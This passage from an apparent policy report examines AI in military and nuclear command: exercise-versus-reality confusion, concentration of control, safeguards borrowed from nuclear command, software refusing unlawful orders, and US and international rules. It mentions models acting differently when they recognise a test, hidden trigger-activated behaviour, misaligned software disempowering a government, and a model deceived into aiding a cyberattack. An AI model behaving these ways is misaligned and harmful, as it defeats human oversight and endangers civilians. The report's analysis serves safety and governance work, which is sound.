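This uncertainty also affects crisis games. A model that identifies a scenario as a game may use nuclear weapons more freely than it would in a real crisis, or it may behave better because it identifies the game as a test. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by telling their models that the consequences were real, but a model may still treat the scenario as a game. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's choices in a simulation predict its choices in a real command post.

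Confusing an exercise with reality is dangerous in either direction in a command chain. In the November 1979 alarm, exercise data looked like a real attack. Software that classified a real situation as an exercise could release real weapons, treating the release as harmless, or ignore a genuine order.

Judging by probability alone would not solve this. Suppose a command holds 1,000 exercises for every real launch order, and 50 of them are so realistic that the software can't tell them from the real thing. Software that always guessed "exercise" for these 51 events would be right 98% of the time but wrong about the only real order. A label showing whether an event is real would help, but the testers' label was wrong in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Software could stop and ask a person whenever the label and the other evidence disagree. That would reduce wrongful actions, but if the link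 to that person had failed, a real order would go unanswered.

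## Proposals and rules for forces partly run by software

A rule that software must stop and ask a person depends on enough people remaining in the chain of command. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that as software replaces these people, an armed force could lose a safeguard it seldom notices, which is the ability of subordinates to refuse orders.

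### What obedient software removes

An order to capture an island becomes thousands of smaller orders as it passes down the chain of command, such as a course for one ship or a target for one gun. The force acts as a whole because people at each level carry out the orders they receive, but they also keep a little room for judgement. A unit can question an order that doesn't match what it sees, an officer can delay a reckless one, and soldiers can refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. A mistaken, forged or illegal order from the top therefore doesn't automatically reach every weapon.

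Software could take over the lower levels of command. The US Air Force's planned drone wingmen are an early step, because one crewed aircraft directs several drones in places that human pilots once filled. A drone mothership could go further by taking a goal, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and assigning the individual flights and attacks itself. The nearest human would then be one level higher up. Torges sees nothing in principle that would stop this process before a single person commands a fully automated force. If the software always obeyed, anyone who corrupted that person's orders would control the whole force.

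The danger grows well before that point, as an invented example shows. Suppose an illegal operation needs twenty battalions, and each human commander has an 80% chance of complying. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all twenty comply is only about 1%. If software runs the battalions and five human commanders direct four each, the chance of full compliance rises to 33%, and with one human commander it is 80%. By reducing the number of commanders, automation also makes valid orders more likely to be carried out. If each commander fails to carry out 1% of valid orders, an operation fails 18% of the time if it needs all twenty commanders, compared with 1% if it needs only one. Real officers watch each other, so their refusals would tend to cluster, but fewer commanders would still mean fewer chances of a refusal.

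Torges names three threats that such concentration would make worse. The first is an outside enemy, who could hack a program that directs much of the force. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists ways to compromise military software, including corrupting its training data, feeding it false sensor readings, and planting hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, so that the software still passes its tests. The second is an insider, who could use an automated force to stage a coup without winning over any soldiers. The third is the software, which could make a catastrophic mistake or, if its aims differed from its owners', use its position to disempower the government.

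Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow a government by force, because seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. But he considers poorly controlled military AI a large and present danger, and expects the two problems to share many remedies. The case for Torges's safeguards doesn't depend on the risk of an AI takeover, since people have hacked military networks and staged coups without AI.

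The simplest answer would be not to build such a force, but Torges expects governments to build one anyway, a step at a time, because autonomous systems don't get tired and a state whose rival automates may feel forced to follow. The United States is investing in autonomy. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, partly to fix a procurement system that lags behind the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). This isn't yet evidence of concentrated control, because a command that buys and prepares drones doesn't necessarily direct them in war.

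### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Torges proposes adapting three kinds of safeguard from nuclear states, which have long had to place overwhelming force under the control of a few people.

Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptography authenticates each order, and engineers harden the systems that carry it. Nuclear forces use authentication codes and permissive action links for similar purposes. These measures work well against forged orders but do not protect against an insider whose orders are genuine.

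Containment limits how much of the force an attacker can reach through one compromised point. Suppose a single control centre directs 10,000 drones, and an enemy has a 1% chance of capturing it in any year. If the drones are divided equally among ten independent centres, each with the same 1% risk, the expected loss stays at 100 drones a year and the chance of losing some drones rises to almost 10%, but the chance of losing all 10,000 becomes negligible. This benefit depends on the centres having different weaknesses. If all ten run the same program, and an enemy has a 0.5% chance each year of finding a flaw that gives it control of every copy, the chance of losing everything is at least 0.5%.

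Soundness of command is a check on the order itself. A two-person rule or secret sharing could require several parties to agree before the force acts, or subordinates might refuse orders that fail a narrow test such as legality. Of the three safeguards, only this one could stop a genuine order from a leader who already commands the whole force.

Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, because both protect their own control against hackers and faulty software. They have less reason to accept soundness of command, which limits what they can do and usually requires their agreement. American nuclear history fits this prediction. Launch crews work under two-person rules and coded locks, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Some other nuclear states decide more collectively, so this resistance isn't universal.

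Torges may be too optimistic about containment. Commanders want a single network because it lets the whole force share information and act together, and buying different software for each part costs more. With containment, they would have to accept slower operations every day to prevent a disaster that may never happen. NORAD, for example, could not get money for a separate test computer until exercise data had caused a false alarm.

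### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison is closest when one order can commit a decisive share of a force, for instance by sending thousands of drones against a capital. Such orders are rare, and waiting an hour for a second approval usually does far less harm than a wrong order could.

Ordinary fighting involves far more decisions. In the war against Iran, American forces struck more than 400 targets a day. Having two people each spend five minutes on every target would take about 67 hours of work a day, which nine full-time staff could do. The time available for each decision is therefore a bigger obstacle to requiring a second approval than the number of decisions. A ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so a second approval would often come too late.

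One solution is to require several approvals only for large steps, such as opening a campaign, sending armed systems into a new area or adding a new class of target. Individual shots would then need only the usual authority. But a leader could achieve the same result as a large step through many small orders, none of which would need a second approval.

Nuclear weapons stay locked nearly all the time, but armed drones may fly every day in a war. Their operators would need working codes in the field, so the locks would restrain no one after the first day. Locks on drones would help most in peacetime at home, which is also where they would be needed against a coup.

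Shared approval may suit software updates better than battlefield decisions. One update can change the behaviour of every drone in a fleet, so whoever can approve it may have more effective control than any commander. Most updates can wait a day for several people to examine and sign them, although an urgent security fix might not be able to wait.

### Should software refuse unlawful orders?

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a future robot should refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful, breaks the rules of engagement or even seems immoral. Replacing soldiers with software removes people who might refuse such orders. A robot that refused to fire on a crowd of protesters would restore part of that check, and threats of punishment wouldn't make it comply.

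The idea of weapons that can refuse has more supporters than it may seem. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, points out that people who call for failsafe mechanisms or self-destruct features are in effect asking for such weapons. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order, which implies that it would object less if they could.

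Software must recognise that an order is unlawful before it can correctly refuse it. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, identifies three difficulties: rules come in different kinds, the meaning of words varies, and applying a rule can require reasoning about the whole situation. Even the ban on attacking hospitals has exceptions, since a hospital can lose its protection if fighters launch attacks from it, though the opposing force must normally give a warning before striking it. Judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive is harder still, because it depends on the military value of the target.

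If unlawful orders were rare, most of the orders that even accurate software refused would be lawful. Suppose it screens 100,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly refuses one lawful order in a thousand. It will refuse about 109 orders, about 100 of them lawful. Some of these mistaken refusals could lead to soldiers' deaths. An enemy could try to cause such refusals, for instance by making a weapon look as if civilians surrounded it.

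Copies of one program don't provide the independence of separate human commanders. If twenty commanders would each independently refuse an illegal order 20% of the time, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will refuse. A program that refuses 90% of the time is much more reliable than any one of them, but if twenty copies receive the same order and respond identically, there is a 10% chance that none will refuse. Someone planning a coup could also test different wordings of the order on a private copy until one worked.

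Holland Michel's main objection would apply even to a program that never made a mistake. If a machine stops someone from breaking the law, that person hasn't chosen to obey it. The more closely the machine's refusals follow the law, the less room its user has to comply deliberately, and Holland Michel thinks this makes it harder to meet the moral and legal standards for using autonomous weapons. The objection is a serious concern for an officer who comes to rely on the refusals, but it is much less convincing for a leader planning a massacre, because stopping the massacre matters more than preserving that leader's chance to comply voluntarily.

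Software that refused only unlawful orders would still lack a human subordinate's freedom to hold back from a lawful attack. The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but don't require them, and a soldier may spare an enemy who could lawfully be killed. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that this freedom is essential to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. Autonomous weapons might follow the law better than soldiers and still use force to the full extent the law allows.

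Software could hold any order to use force inside its own country and refer it to a second authority outside the commander's control. This narrow form of refusal seems the easiest to defend, because such orders are rare and fairly easy to recognise, and most of them could wait.

The US government has been moving in the opposite direction in its contracts with AI companies. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It then took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. A presidential memorandum in June also barred companies from disabling models the government has deployed, as Constantin (2026)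 reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

That bar is reasonable in one respect, because a company that can switch off an army's software gives an enemy another point to attack, and voters didn't choose the company's managers. But the bar also removes an outside check on insiders. Software that refused only unlawful orders would be compatible with "any lawful use", so the dispute would then be over who writes the test of lawfulness. If the commander's own staff write it, the test will probably be weakest against the commander's own unlawful orders.

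### Authority tiers and limits set beforehand

In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli proposes that a mechanism outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware that the model doesn't control, decide whether each action is authorised, because safeguards inside a model share its blind spots. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers passed off their operation to a model as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work in a campaign of attempted break-ins against about thirty organisations.

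The authority an action requires would depend on its stakes. Software could collect sensor data or reposition a drone by itself, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort the action if approval didn't arrive. It would also hand the decision to a person whenever its inputs became less trustworthy or its proposed action conflicted with its own assessment.

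This design favours the "never" side, because a high-stakes attack stops if the operator does not respond. An enemy who jams the link can prevent every strike that needs approval, and a ship that aborts its defensive fire may sink. The tiers would have to account for the harm from not acting as well as from acting.

The tiers also depend on correct information about the target. The American database listed the school in Minab as part of a naval base, so a tier system that used the same database might have required less scrutiny for the strike. Oktenli points out that harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result, and the tiers don't fully solve this problem. Moving one drone is low-stakes, but moving 500 of them to a border, one at a time, could look like preparation for an invasion.

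In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US military's National Defense University, object to any reliance on late approval. By the time a strike reaches a person for approval, they argue, the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that restrict the choice. Approving every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. Their alternative, SYNTHComm, builds the commander's intent and limits into the software before the operation.

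An article in Breaking Defense represents the software's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies. Slow-changing elements, such as the mission's purpose and legal limits, have low frequencies, and quick reactions to events have high ones. The governed behaviour is in effect S(f) = W(f) × A(f), where A(f) is the strength of the software's behaviour at frequency *f* and W(f) is the weight that designers give it. For example, a weight of 1 at low frequencies and 0.2 at high ones would keep the mission's purpose intact and cut quick reactions to a fifth of their strength.

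Annett and Giordano's diagnosis is more convincing than their mathematics. Frequency measures how quickly behaviour changes, not whether it is lawful or wise. For example, a drone may have to swerve away from a missile as quickly as it would turn to attack a car. They also don't explain how to turn a rule about protecting civilians into a weight, and they report no tests. Concrete limits, such as a map boundary, a list of permitted targets and an expiry time, would be easier to build and check.

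In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposed an earlier version of the idea, in which people authorise an autonomous system through "advance control directives" that keep them morally and legally responsible for what it does. All these schemes resemble pre-delegation, with software in place of the lower commanders. They also give more effective control to whoever translates the commander's intent into code.

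Armed forces could combine the two designs, using built-in limits for thousands of small actions and human approval for the few irreversible actions. Neither would offer much protection against an insider at the top, because the same commander could set the tiers, write the limits and give the approval.

### What US rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that the defence secretary can change without Congress. The latest known version, issued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, credited the directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow people to end an engagement.

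The directive covers targeting software inside a weapon, but not necessarily a separate program that recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), officials have revealed little about which weapons go through the Pentagon's reviews, so it is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. Just Security found neither reports that the United States has fielded offensive, fully autonomous weapons nor an official statement that it hasn't.

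On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology or gradually weaken them.

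Congress may put parts of the policy into law. A defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would do this for some of the testing rules for fully autonomous weapons and would require the Pentagon to report incidents, but it doesn't specify what human judgement involves. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. It argues that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where current AI is most fragile and no human can step in. That is a good reason for caution, but requiring live approval would make autonomous weapons useless when communications fail.

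The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. This policy covers some software as well as formal authority, but it doesn't expressly cover software that helps a president decide. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop also covered actions that inform the decision, but the review is a policy document that a later administration can replace.

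### International commitments

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. This was the first joint US-China statement of that position, but it created no inspections, technical standards or legal duties.

The statement also covers only a small part of nuclear command. According to Shanahan, US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: force management, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. The statement concerns the decision, but AI is already entering the planning and monitoring that come before it. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control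 to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). As with the report about the Chinese ship, a leader who has formal authority over the decision can still be given a false account.

Other commitments have a wider scope but less support from the states that matter most. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, published in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons and recommends training people to resist automation bias. It isn't binding, and although more than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, China and Russia had not. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications, but several nuclear-armed states voted against it. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present endorsed the final declaration, and the United States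 and China did not.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons have been even slower. A UN expert group has met since the 2010s, and the UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security reported in July 2026 that states had not agreed on one, partly because they disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. In November, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) was still calling for agreements that would turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

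| Rule or commitment | Status | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Authority over weapons and the targeting software inside them |
| US defence act for 2025 | Statement of policy in law | Human execution of nuclear orders, plus software in weapons and authentication |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Executive policy | Nuclear decisions and actions critical to informing them |
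| US-China statement, 2024 | Political statement | Formal authority over nuclear use only |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Political commitment | Weapons and decision-support software |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Non-binding | AI throughout nuclear command systems |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty by July 2026 | Mainly weapons, not software that advises people |

### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

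A government can check its own nuclear systems for AI without a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that include AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

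Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that people made the important judgements and that testing could validate the technology. She thinks none of this is safe to assume once AI supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice to leaders. AI companies generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI, so either group could miss a weakness in how the two interact.

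Shanahan also wants governments to examine AI in every system that feeds a nuclear decision, not only in the dedicated nuclear network. Even that network has received too little scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) observes that researchers and policymakers have paid less attention to the network's modernisation than to new missiles, submarines and bombers.

A useful review would trace each warning from the sensor to the president and record every program that changes, filters or summarises it. Reviewers could then check whether any warnings that appear separate pass through the same model. They could also insert a false report into an exercise, or remove a real one, and see whether anyone notices. These tests would cover both wrongful action and failure to act, and a government could run them without revealing the results to its rivals.

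The same secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to know whether a government had fixed the problems the reviewers found. A review every few years would also miss many changes, since American launch control software changes about twice a year and commercial AI models often change faster. A government would therefore have to repeat part of the review whenever an update could affect a warning or an order.
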